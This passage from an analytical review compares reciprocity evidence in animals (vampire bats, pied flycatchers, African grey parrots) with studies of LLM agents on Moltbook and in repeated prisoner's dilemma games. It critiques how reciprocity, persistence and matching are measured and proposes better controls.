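Vampire bats are the best-known case in which a biologist tried to remove these complications. About 70% of the food-sharing Wilkinson saw in the wild was mothers feeding their young, and adults shared mostly with relatives they often roosted with. In *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*, Carter (2015) addressed this by studying captive bats that were all equally familiar with each other but differed in how closely they were related. Over two years, Carter withheld food from 20 bats in 48 trials and recorded which of the others fed them.

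The amount of food a bat had received from a partner was a better predictor than kinship of how much it gave that partner. Donors often approached the hungry bat, so they were probably not giving in to harassment. But the timing test again found that, within a pair, the amount of blood a bat gave in one trial did not depend on how much it had received in the previous one. Carter concluded that the results fitted reciprocity without demonstrating contingency. Bats that are equally familiar may also have favourite neighbours.

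Carter then tested what happens when a partner stops giving, using seven pairs of females that had shared food before. Four of the pairs were mothers and their adult daughters. Carter temporarily prevented the two bats in each pair from feeding each other, so a hungry bat could get food only from others. If the bats had been playing tit-for-tat, they should have shared less once they could feed each other again, but their bonds appeared unaffected. The hungry bats also didn't make up for the missing donor by getting more food from other partners, so there was no sign of quick partner switching.

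This is good evidence against strict tit-for-tat, especially between mothers and daughters, but weaker evidence against reciprocity in general. The sample was only seven pairs, more than half of them close kin. More importantly, Carter had stopped the partners from sharing. They hadn't refused, and even a reciprocator may excuse a partner that can't help. Testing for the slower kind of exchange that Carter expects in such bonds would require partners that, over a long period, can feed a hungry bat but don't.

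### Moltbook

The largest public record of AI agents dealing with each other comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in late January 2026. People set up the agents, which then write posts and reply to each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analyses the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents produced nearly 129,000 posts and comments.

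Holtz drew a link from agent A to agent B if A had replied to anything B wrote. Of the 70,145 links, 19.7% had a matching link in the other direction. Network researchers call this fraction reciprocity, but it includes any two agents that replied to each other, even if each did so only once, days apart, about unrelated things.

Holtz considers 0.197 low, because studies of some human social networks have found values between 0.3 and 0.7. But it looks high compared with chance, since it is about a hundred times what random links would produce. The agents had formed only about 0.2% of all possible links, so if the same number of links had been placed at random, only about 0.2% of them would have been returned.

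Random placement is too easy a standard, however, because some agents reply far more than others. If one agent on a site of 1,000 replies to 900 of the others, and 50 agents reply to it for unrelated reasons, about 45 of those pairs will be two-way by chance. A fairer comparison uses a null model, a randomised version of the network that preserves how active and how popular each agent is.

Hou and Ji (2026) made this comparison in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, using data from 2 February. They shuffled who replied to whom, but kept how many agents each agent replied to and how many replied to it. In a sample of 5,000 agents, groups of three that included a two-way link were rarer in the real network than in the shuffled ones, but so were nearly all connected groups of three, including those with only one-way links. The shortage of two-way links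 may therefore be part of a general shortage of connected groups, so it isn't clear that agents were especially unlikely to reply to those that had replied to them.

Studies of Moltbook also disagree about how common reciprocity is. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 1%, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) at 1.09%. Both link each commenter only to the author of the post. If A comments on B's post and B replies to A underneath, Holtz would count a link each way, but Price and colleagues would count only A's link to B, so they miss the most natural way for an author to reply. Their data also included no more than 100 comments per post, so they treat their measurements of the comment network as lower bounds.

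The measured rate of reciprocity also depends on whether a researcher counts links or pairs. Holtz's 70,145 links joined 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs had links in both directions. Those pairs made up 10.9% of all pairs but contained 19.7% of the links.

The dates matter as well. Holtz's data end on 31 January. Li found that four accounts produced about a third of all the comments in a longer dataset, almost all on 5 February. An account that comments on everything creates thousands of links that nobody returns, which may partly explain why later figures are lower. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.1% over nine days, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.3% over forty. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports 12.9%, so no single number can be taken as a property of the site.

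The comparison with people is more consistent. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared Moltbook up to the end of July with Reddit during the six months in 2008 after its users could first create their own communities. Two-way exchanges were more common on Reddit, while Moltbook had more cases of one agent commenting on two others that neither responded to it nor had contact with each other.

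### Why replies are weak evidence

None of these figures measures help. A bat that regurgitates blood gives up food, but an agent gives up very little by posting a comment, and the comment may not help anyone. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model to classify how comments related to the posts above them, and it labeled 64.6% as having no argumentative connection. An agent that doesn't return a comment like that isn't cheating anyone. The low reciprocity on Moltbook is therefore poor evidence about whether the agents would repay real help, as high reciprocity would also have been.

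Much of the commenting also follows a routine. Many agents run on OpenClaw, a program that activates the agent at regular intervals. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agent then downloads a list of instructions from Moltbook and follows it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. They found that 91.4% of post authors never commented under their own posts. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts in the feed. An agent that replies to whatever is at the top of the feed is like an animal that grooms whoever is beside it.

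Changes to agents' instructions can look like changes in their relationships. Agents mostly ignored general advice to upvote good posts until the site made upvoting an explicit step in its list of instructions. An observer who didn't know about the edit might have taken the extra votes for growing goodwill. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents respond strongly to social rewards, but they may be responding to the whole audience rather than to any particular partner.

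*MoltGraph* (2026) looked at comments by three agents in one community and found that other agents followed up on the same post in 97.32% of cases. It treats the comments as triggers for the later activity, but on a busy post another comment would probably have arrived anyway. The percentage is the same for all three agents, which suggests that it depends more on which posts they commented on than on what they wrote.

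It is also unclear how many of the agents acted independently. Li cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 human accounts controlled 1.5 million registered agents, and a press investigation that found people could post as any agent. One person running two accounts can make them reply to each other, so their exchanges need not be reciprocity. Zhang and colleagues found signs of such coordination in 13.7% of agents. Even when two accounts belong to different people, a person may have told an agent whom to answer. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and habits of engagement, and adds that some owners probably give their agents much more freedom than others.

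Li tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that runs on a schedule should post regularly and score low, while one that a person prompts now and then should score high. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li interprets the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

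Zerhoudi and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second interpretation. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing, but they often acted several times within a second, which no person could do by hand. They were probably running in automated bursts. Li analyzed only posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues also analyzed comments, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But irregular timing alone can't establish that a person was involved, and it is uncertain how much of the activity on Moltbook people directed. Hou and Ji recommend treating the site as a mixed system of humans and AI.

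### More informative logs

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running the agents themselves. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put 50 agents in a closed social network with public posts, group chats and direct messages. Each agent had a fixed personality, a memory it wrote itself, and no assigned goal. Reciprocity in direct messages was 0.82, so language models can evidently produce a lot of two-way exchange in the right setting. We can't tell how much of the difference from Moltbook comes from memory, because the agents also had a private channel and received notifications that prompted them to respond.

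Alisch and colleagues also restarted the same world ten times, which no biologist can do with a colony of bats. In each run, most pairs of agents soon stopped talking, and a few stayed in contact for seven hours or more. Some of the same pairs formed in several runs, more often than in a null model that preserved how many lasting partners each agent had. The agents had no shared history at the start of a run, so a pair that forms repeatedly must depend partly on the agents' fixed characters. An observer who saw only one run might have attributed the whole relationship to the exchanges within it. However, the result held only for the main combination of model and personalities.

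Simulated agents can also show something like the emotional accounting that Schino and Aureli propose. *Sentipolis* (2026) gave agents emotions and memories that changed with experience, and found that one agent's investment in a relationship closely matched the other's. Its measure of this match was above 0.87 for every model. Each agent may have been responding to how the other treated it, but a pleasant conversation they shared could also raise both scores without either agent repaying the other.

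Logs of agents at work could record help that uses up some of the helper's resources. Suppose a company's coding agents can ask each other to review their code, and each review uses part of the reviewer's computing budget. A useful log would list every request, including refused ones, and how much computing each review used. It would also identify each agent's owner and contain the agent's instructions and what it remembered about its partner at the time.

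The refusals matter because totals can mislead. If agent A reviews code for B on 36 of 40 requests and for C on 9 of 10, it accepts 90% of requests from each, but the totals alone would suggest that it favours B. Relying on those totals is the same mistake as counting minutes of grooming without accounting for the hours the animals spent together. With refusals recorded, a researcher could check whether A becomes less willing to help B after B turns it down, compared with A's willingness to help C over the same period. Without that comparison, A might seem to retaliate when it was only short of computing budget.

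B's refusal to help A is more informative when A's earlier behaviour didn't cause it. If B refuses because A has been unhelpful, A's later behaviour may just continue whatever made it unhelpful before. If B refuses because its owner has cut its budget, a change in how A treats B afterwards is better evidence that A is responding to the refusal. A might still know about the cut and make allowances, so the log needs to show what A knew.

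## What sequences of moves reveal about a language model's strategy

The record of a repeated game is much easier to interpret than a log of requests, because both players move in every round and the experimenter sets the payoffs. Researchers work out which rule an agent seems to follow, usually by checking how often it cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

### Four probabilities and three contrasts

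Let p_CD be the probability that an agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. The first letter is the agent's own move, so p_DC is the probability that it cooperates after a round in which it defected and its partner cooperated. p_CC applies after mutual cooperation and p_DD after mutual defection. If only the partner defected in 20 rounds, and the agent cooperated in the next round 12 of those times, the estimate of p_CD is 0.6.

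*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* combines the four probabilities into three contrasts:

- Reciprocity, the effect of the partner's last move, is [(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)]/2.
- Persistence, the effect of the agent's own last move, is [(p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD)]/2.
- Matching, the interaction between the two, is [(p_CC + p_DD) − (p_CD + p_DC)]/2. It is high for an agent that cooperates after the players made the same move and defects after they made different ones.

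Suppose an agent has p_CC = 0.9, p_CD = 0.6, p_DC = 0.4 and p_DD = 0.1. Its reciprocity is (1.3 − 0.7)/2 = 0.3, its persistence is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and its matching is 0. The agent responds to its partner, but its own last move has a larger effect on what it does next.

Simple rules give simple scores:

| Rule | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
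| Unconditional cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat own last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay-lose-shift responds to its partner but scores 0 for reciprocity. After its partner defects, it defects if it had cooperated itself and cooperates if it had defected. These responses cancel out in the average, so an agent with a reciprocity score of 0 may still respond to its partner. A researcher can avoid this problem by calculating the partner's effect separately after the agent's own cooperation and after its own defection. The first effect is p_CC − p_CD, which equals reciprocity plus matching. The second is p_DC − p_DD, which equals reciprocity minus matching.

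Researchers often use p_CD − p_DC to measure reciprocity instead, but this difference equals persistence minus reciprocity, because p_CC and p_DD cancel when the formula for reciprocity is subtracted from the formula for persistence. Tit-for-tat scores −1 on this measure, so a positive score seems to mean that the agent rewards defection. The agent in the example scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it would appear to reward defection even though it cooperates less after its partner defects.

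### Asking a model and watching it play

The most direct way to get the four probabilities is to describe a single previous round to a model and ask for its next move. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) did this 50 times per outcome with each model, using the letters L and R for cooperation and defection. The table shows four of the models, with the contrasts calculated from their answers.

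| Model | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.16 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o have the same reciprocity score, but they would behave differently after a mistake. Claude defected only when its partner had defected and it had not, while GPT-4o defected after any defection, including its own. An agent that followed GPT-4o's answers would therefore never return to cooperation after a single defection.

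But these differences disappeared when the five models played each other. Pal and colleagues told them the game would last at least ten rounds, and both players cooperated in every round of all 15 pairings. From those games alone, a researcher could have estimated only p_CC, not the other three probabilities.

A model may respond differently to a described round than to one it has played. One round of history may also be too little to predict its next move. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds, Claude defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that, so its p_CC of 1 would be wrong for some histories.

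Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, estimated the same probabilities from play. In one tournament, three models played each other, a random player and a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy. After rounds in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 62.6% of the time, compared with 9.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Based on their figures, reciprocity was higher than persistence for Gemini (0.45 and 0.39) but lower for GPT-4o mini (0.34 and 0.49).

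All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves, so the estimates of how they behaved after a defection are based on far fewer rounds and are less reliable than the others. In another tournament, where each game had a 75% chance of ending after every round, GPT-4o mini never played a round after one of its own defections, so its p_DC and p_DD could not be estimated.

### The payoff-scaling study

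*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports a much larger set of games. Five models each played 2,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves, for a total of 200,000 decisions. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties in place of rewards. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by the same number, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran the games in five languages and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

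| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 | 37.1% and 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 | 43.8% and 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 | 68.2% and 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.095 | 0.749 | 39.9% and 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 | 27.4% and 91.0% |

Persistence was higher than reciprocity in every model, though only barely in Claude. Four of the models still cooperated more after their partner had cooperated, so they were not ignoring their partner. Qwen was slightly more likely to cooperate after its partner had defected, but the study doesn't establish why.

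Some of this persistence may come from differences between agents rather than a habit of repeating the last move. If half the agents in an experiment always cooperate and half always defect, every cooperation follows a cooperation and every defection follows a defection. Persistence across the whole group is then 1, even though no agent's choice depends on its previous move.

Something similar probably happened with Qwen, because its cooperation depended heavily on the instruction. It cooperated 79.8% of the time when told it was selfish and 7.2% when told it was cooperative. (The researchers suggest that a model might read "cooperative" as willing to cooperate with the interrogators.) Suppose each agent chose at random in every round, cooperating at the average rate for its instruction. An agent that had just cooperated would probably be one of the "selfish" ones, and would cooperate again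 74% of the time. An agent that had just defected would cooperate 20% of the time. Persistence would then be 0.54, so the instructions alone could account for much of Qwen's 0.749.

The researchers also labeled each agent's ten moves with the simple rule they most resembled. A program checked whether unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift would have produced exactly those moves. If none would have, a small neural network trained on artificial games picked the closest. Of 24,000 sequences, including those from a sixth model, 2,277 got the tit-for-tat label, and 94.6% of those matched no rule exactly. A model that gets this label more often may only be making moves that look a little more like tit-for-tat.

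However, the network nearly always labeled an unbroken run of mutual cooperation as unconditional cooperation, although such a run fits tit-for-tat just as well. The labels therefore don't show that the models rarely behaved as tit-for-tat would.

All five models changed their behaviour when every penalty was multiplied by the same number. This is the study's most surprising result, because rescaling doesn't change how the moves compare, so a player that cares only about its total penalty should behave as before. In English, Grok cooperated 14% of the time at the smallest scale and 100% at the largest. Qwen tended to cooperate less as the penalties grew, while GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more.

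Much of this change appeared in the first round, when there was no earlier move to respond to. Grok's cooperation rate varied across the scales by 76 percentage points in the first round and by 62 points in later rounds. Three of the other models also had a wider range in the first round, although that round has fewer decisions, which tends to exaggerate the range. A model can therefore become much more cooperative without becoming more reciprocal, and a cooperation rate measured at one scale may not hold at another.

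### Sorting models by their response to the partner

Affonso compares many more models but uses less of each record, ignoring the model's own last move. Affonso sorts the models into four groups by the two rates below.

| Model | Group | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict reciprocator | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Strict reciprocator | 72.2% | 1.5% |
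| Gemini 3 Pro | Grudge-holder | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Unconditional defector | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Anti-reciprocator | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The contrast between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is large enough to be informative, but the distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much weaker. Affonso compares the grudge-holders to grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. Tit-for-tat also defects straight after a defection, but it cooperates again once its partner does. The two strategies therefore differ in the rounds after the partner resumes cooperating, and Affonso's two rates mix those rounds with all the others. GPT-4.1 also counts as a strict reciprocator even though it forgave defections less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

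Leaving out the model's own last move can also make persistence look like reciprocity. For example, an agent might ignore its partner and repeat its own last move 90% of the time. If it plays against tit-for-tat, one of Affonso's scripted opponents, the partner's last move is a copy of the agent's move from two rounds ago. After the partner cooperates, the agent will cooperate if it has repeated its move twice (0.9 × 0.9) or changed it twice (0.1 × 0.1), which happens 82% of the time. After the partner defects, the agent will cooperate only 18% of the time. It would look like a strong reciprocator, although its reciprocity score from the four probabilities is 0.

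This can't be the whole explanation for models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which played against many kinds of opponent. But Affonso ran only one trial for each combination of frontier model, game and opponent, so small differences between those models mean little.

Affonso's result for Llama 3.3 70B is the hardest to accept as a stable trait. When Pal and colleagues asked the same model for its moves, it clearly reciprocated, cooperating in 49 of 50 answers after it alone had defected and in 13 of 50 after its partner alone had defected. Affonso pooled rounds from several games and many opponents, while Pal and colleagues described one round of one game, and either difference could explain the conflict. Calling this model an anti-reciprocator would be rash until somebody runs both procedures on the same game.

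### Groups that match people only in total

Some researchers hope to use language models in place of people in social experiments. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by comparing models with hundreds of people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on a network in an earlier experiment. In one version, 625 players sat on a grid with about four neighbours each. Each player made one choice per round that applied to all their neighbours, so they could not punish one defector without punishing their other neighbours too.

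Nine language models took the human players' places in turn, and a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human cooperation rate. As in the human experiment, its cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Some agreement was to be expected, since the researchers had picked this model because its totals were close to the human ones. The model was a poor match for how individual human players behaved, which the researchers had not used to choose it.

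On the grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. The simulated players averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Far fewer of the simulated players were very cooperative or very uncooperative.

The simulated players differed from people even more in how they responded to their neighbours. This analysis is the same as the one with the four probabilities, but it uses the share of neighbours who cooperated instead of one partner's move. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly in a straight line with that share, with one line for players who had just cooperated and another for those who had just defected. Among players who had just cooperated, the simulated players' chances of cooperating differed from the human ones by 39 percentage points on average. Among those who had just defected, the simulated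 players' line sloped the opposite way from the human line.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the simulated players with players that chose at random. The average gap after a cooperation shrank to 25 points, which is still large, but some of the mismatch may come from people being less consistent than the model. Two groups can evidently reach similar levels of cooperation through different rules, so they might react differently if somebody introduced a few defectors.

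### Copies that behave alike

In every game of the payoff-scaling study, both players were copies of the same model. Copies tend to act alike in the same circumstances, which can look like reciprocity.

Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time under one prompt and 10% under another, choosing at random in every round. Two copies play many games under each prompt, and a researcher analyses all the games together. Most rounds of mutual cooperation come from the first prompt and most rounds of mutual defection from the second, so each is usually followed by more of the same. The probability that a copy cooperates is 0.89 after mutual cooperation, 0.50 after a round in which only one copy cooperated, and 0.11 after mutual defection. Reciprocity and persistence both come out at 0.39, even though neither copy responded to anything the other did. If the researcher analyses each prompt separately,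 both scores fall to 0.

The round number can have the same effect, because both copies may start to defect as they approach a known final round. A careful analysis would therefore compare rounds at the same stage of the game and under the same prompt.

Two copies that always make the same move never produce a round in which only one of them defects, so p_CD and p_DC cannot be calculated. The researcher can still calculate p_CC − p_DD, but this equals reciprocity plus persistence, and further play will not separate the two. In practice, most models are random enough that their copies sometimes make different moves. Even so, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* omits 38 of the 250 combinations of model, language and scale from its plots of the contrasts, because at least one of the four outcomes occurred fewer than 30 times.

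Copies may also cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice. Suppose two agents are both about to cooperate, and one considers defecting. It believes that if it defects, its partner will turn out to have defected too with probability *b*. With the usual payoffs, it would get 1 if the partner also defects and 5 if the partner still cooperates, for an average of *b* + 5(1 − *b*), or 5 − 4*b*. Mutual cooperation brings 3, so cooperating is better whenever *b* is more than one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, but it can produce steady cooperation without reciprocity.

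In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cooperate more with partners they are told are similar to them. They gave nine models a score from 0 to 100% for how similar their partner was, then had them play a single round, so the models could neither repay earlier help nor be repaid later. Without a score, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

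Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher scores. Each figure comes from only ten answers, so the percentages are rough, but six models jumped from no cooperation to full cooperation, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at high scores even when the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues also cite a study in which cooperation depended more on whether a model expected its partner to reason the same way than on whether the partner was the same model.

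This experiment shows that similarity can produce cooperation in a single round. It doesn't show how much of the cooperation in longer games between copies comes from similarity, since models in those games may not know what they are playing against. An experimenter could find out by keeping the partner's moves the same and changing only what the prompt says about its identity. If the agent cooperates less when told its partner is a different model, some of its cooperation depended on similarity.

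### Continuing the pattern in the prompt

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and the prompt in a repeated game usually lists the earlier moves. If that list shows nine rounds of mutual cooperation, the model might cooperate in the tenth because that continues the pattern. If the partner then starts to defect, the list fills with defections, and the model might defect more often for the same reason, which would look like retaliation.

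No one seems to have tested this explanation directly in the prisoner's dilemma. The nearest evidence comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), in a task with no partner. The researchers told models to choose between two actions with set probabilities, ten times in a row. The models saw their earlier choices in one condition but not in the other. When told to use equal probabilities and shown their earlier choices, five of the six models mostly alternated, switching action in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action.

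In a prisoner's dilemma, alternation like this would give a strongly negative persistence score. The alternation probably came from the instruction to choose evenly, because when the probabilities were unequal, several models that saw their earlier choices picked the same action almost every time. So a list of a model's own moves can affect its next move even without a partner, but it doesn't necessarily make the model repeat itself. This task doesn't show how the same models would treat a list of moves in a game.

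The answers that Pal and colleagues collected count against the simplest kind of copying, at least for Claude Sonnet 4. When the prompt said that both players had defected by choosing R, the model chose L all 50 times, so it wasn't repeating the letter it had just seen. GPT-4o's answers are more ambiguous. It chose R whenever either player had chosen R, which could be a strict response to defection or a response to the letter itself. A single round is also too short to contain much of a pattern, so we can't infer from these results what either model would do after a long game.

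Many experiments label the moves with neutral letters, and Affonso also chose new letters at random for each trial. This prevents a model's preference for a particular letter from distorting the results. But the letters stayed the same within a trial, so a model could still continue the sequence of letters.

A better test would change the letters in every round and tell the model what they mean, so that cooperation might be J in one round and F in the next. A model that responds to cooperation and defection should play as before, while one that only continues a sequence of letters should lose track of its partner's behaviour. Another test would show the model the same list of moves but say that the second player was somebody else's partner. If the model still "retaliates" against its own partner, it is not repaying what that partner did. It is responding to the list, or perhaps following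 generalised reciprocity. Both tests would be easier to interpret with a scripted partner, because the agent's earlier moves could not have influenced the partner's.

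## Experiments in which the partner's behaviour is controlled

Even when an experimenter controls the partner's behaviour, it can be unclear what the agent is reacting to. The agent might help less after any defection, whoever was responsible, or only when it meets the partner that defected. It might also take into account whether that partner had a choice. Experiments on animals have so far separated these possibilities better than experiments on language models.

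### Pied flycatchers and stuffed owls

Krama (2007), in *Mobbing Behaviour in Birds*, describes experiments in Latvia that tested whether pied flycatchers help neighbours that have helped them. These small songbirds readily nest in boxes, often close to one another. When an owl settles near a nest, the parents mob it, flying around it, sometimes diving at it, and calling loudly to drive it away. Neighbours may join in.

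The simplest experiment used 17 pairs of neighbouring birds' nests. The researchers caught both parents at one nest and held them for 15 minutes while a stuffed owl stood beside the other nest. They played recordings of the missing birds' alarm calls so that the birds would seem to be at home but unwilling to help. An hour later they put the owl at the nest of the birds they had caught, and the neighbours came to help in only four of the 17 cases. At 17 other pairs of nests, where the researchers caught no birds, the neighbours helped each other every time.

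A later version let the birds choose which neighbour to help. It used groups of three nests, A, B and C, about 50 metres apart. The researchers first put an owl at nest A while the owners of B were in captivity and the owners of C were free to help, which they always did. An hour later, the researchers put owls at B and C at the same time. Carter reports that the owners of A helped those of C in 30 of 32 trials. Both neighbours had an owl at their nest and were about the same distance away, so a general readiness to mob owls can't explain the preference.

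B's owners had recently been in captivity, however, and might have mobbed too feebly to attract help. The researchers checked this by putting an owl only at B's nest. In 8 of 9 trials, C helped B and A did not, which suggests that B's mobbing could attract help. C had also been at the first owl, where it could have noticed B's absence, but still helped B. A's refusal therefore probably came from its own experience of B rather than from B's reputation.

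Leimar and McNamara still see reasons to consider other explanations. The parents nearest an owl usually start the mob, and birds that join later run less risk and also benefit if the owl leaves the area, so the help a neighbour gets could be a by-product benefit. Krama, Vrublevska and colleagues (2012), in *You mob my owl, I'll mob yours*, tested this by varying the distance between nests. Neighbours 20 to 24 metres apart always helped each other, whatever had happened before. At 69 to 84 metres, birds helped only neighbours that had helped them. A by-product benefit explains well why close neighbours always helped, since an owl 20 metres away threatens both nests, but it doesn't explain why distant neighbours were selective.

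B's owners were already mobbing the owl when A had to decide, so A could have seen or heard that it would have company. This counts against the explanation that A stayed away because mobbing alone is dangerous and it expected to find no other birds mobbing at B's nest. Carter also mentions Richard Connor's suggestion that A stayed away from B to avoid catching parasites. That suggestion would have to account for why C, which had the same chance to notice B's absence, was willing to go.

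Other critics doubted that a bird risks anything by joining a mob. Krama's thesis reports relevant experiments with pine martens, which raid nests. At 56 sites, the researchers put a quail egg in each of two nestboxes and played mobbing calls from one of them for 20 minutes. Martens raided 13 of the boxes with calls and only one of the silent boxes. When the researchers later compared 15 minutes of calling with two minutes, 22 of the 23 raided boxes were those with 15 minutes of calling. Mobbing is evidently risky, but the danger in these experiments was to the nest where the calls were played. A bird that helps its neighbour calls mostly at the neighbour's nest, so this is better evidence of a risk to the bird receiving help than to the helper.

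The most informative flycatcher experiment varied why a neighbour failed to help. Carter describes how, in 2013, Indrikis Krams and colleagues removed B's owners while A faced the owl. In one condition they played B's alarm calls, so that B seemed present but unwilling to help. In the other they played nothing, so that B was absent. When B later needed help, A came in 2 of 20 cases after the apparent refusal and in 20 of 21 cases after the absence.

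A had received no help from B in either condition, so A can't have been following a rule such as "go where you got help before". The recordings must have caused the difference, and the natural interpretation is that A held the refusal against B and excused the absence. The recordings might instead have marked B's nest as dangerous, although danger at a neighbour's nest usually brings flycatchers out to help. If vampire bats make similar allowances, that could explain why their bonds survived when Carter kept them from feeding each other.

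### The yoked control and the parrots

A yoked control removes the partner's choice more directly. The agent receives the same things in the same order as in an earlier session, but the partner no longer decides any of it. Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues used this control with eight parrots in *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm* (2019).

The parrots worked in pairs, in neighbouring compartments with a transparent wall between them. A bird chose one of two coloured tokens and handed it to the experimenter in exchange for food. The "selfish" token brought a sunflower seed to the bird that chose it. The "prosocial" token brought a seed to each bird. The experiment then went through these steps:

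1. One bird made all the choices for a whole session, so its partner had no chance to repay it. The birds chose the prosocial token 48.8% of the time, which is about what they would do by picking at random.
2. The two birds took turns to choose. The share of prosocial choices rose to 69.8%.
3. The experimenter repeated the turn-taking session without the partner's choices. The first bird still chose in every other trial. In the trials between, the experimenter picked up, in full view, whichever token the partner had picked at that point in the earlier session, and handed out the same rewards. The partner sat in its compartment and got its seeds, but it had no say.
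4. The researchers compared the first bird's choices in the two sessions. If the bird had been responding to its partner's generosity, it should have chosen the prosocial token less often once the partner wasn't choosing.

The share was 71.3% in the yoked sessions, so it hadn't fallen. This suggests that a bird that had just received a seed tended to pick the kind of token that had produced it, which is a simpler explanation than reciprocity. Krasheninnikova and colleagues call this reinforcement learning and say that they can't rule it out. In the turn-taking sessions, the birds chose the prosocial token in 80.4% of trials after their partner had done so, and in 51.9% after their partner had been selfish. From these figures alone, a researcher might well have concluded that the parrots were repaying each other.

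The yoked sessions can't establish it either, partly because the analysis compared only the average share of prosocial choices. In the turn-taking sessions, 163 of the 240 partner choices analysed were prosocial. A bird that followed its partner at the rates above would therefore choose the prosocial token 71% of the time overall, the same as a bird that ignored its partner and chose that token at random in 71% of trials. The parrots could have stopped following their partners in the yoked sessions without changing the average. It would be better to calculate the two rates separately in the yoked sessions too, and check whether the 28.5-point gap had shrunk.

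Krasheninnikova and colleagues acknowledge that the parrots may have been reciprocating with the experimenter, who visibly picked up the tokens. The parrots would have been less likely to reciprocate with a machine that released the tokens.

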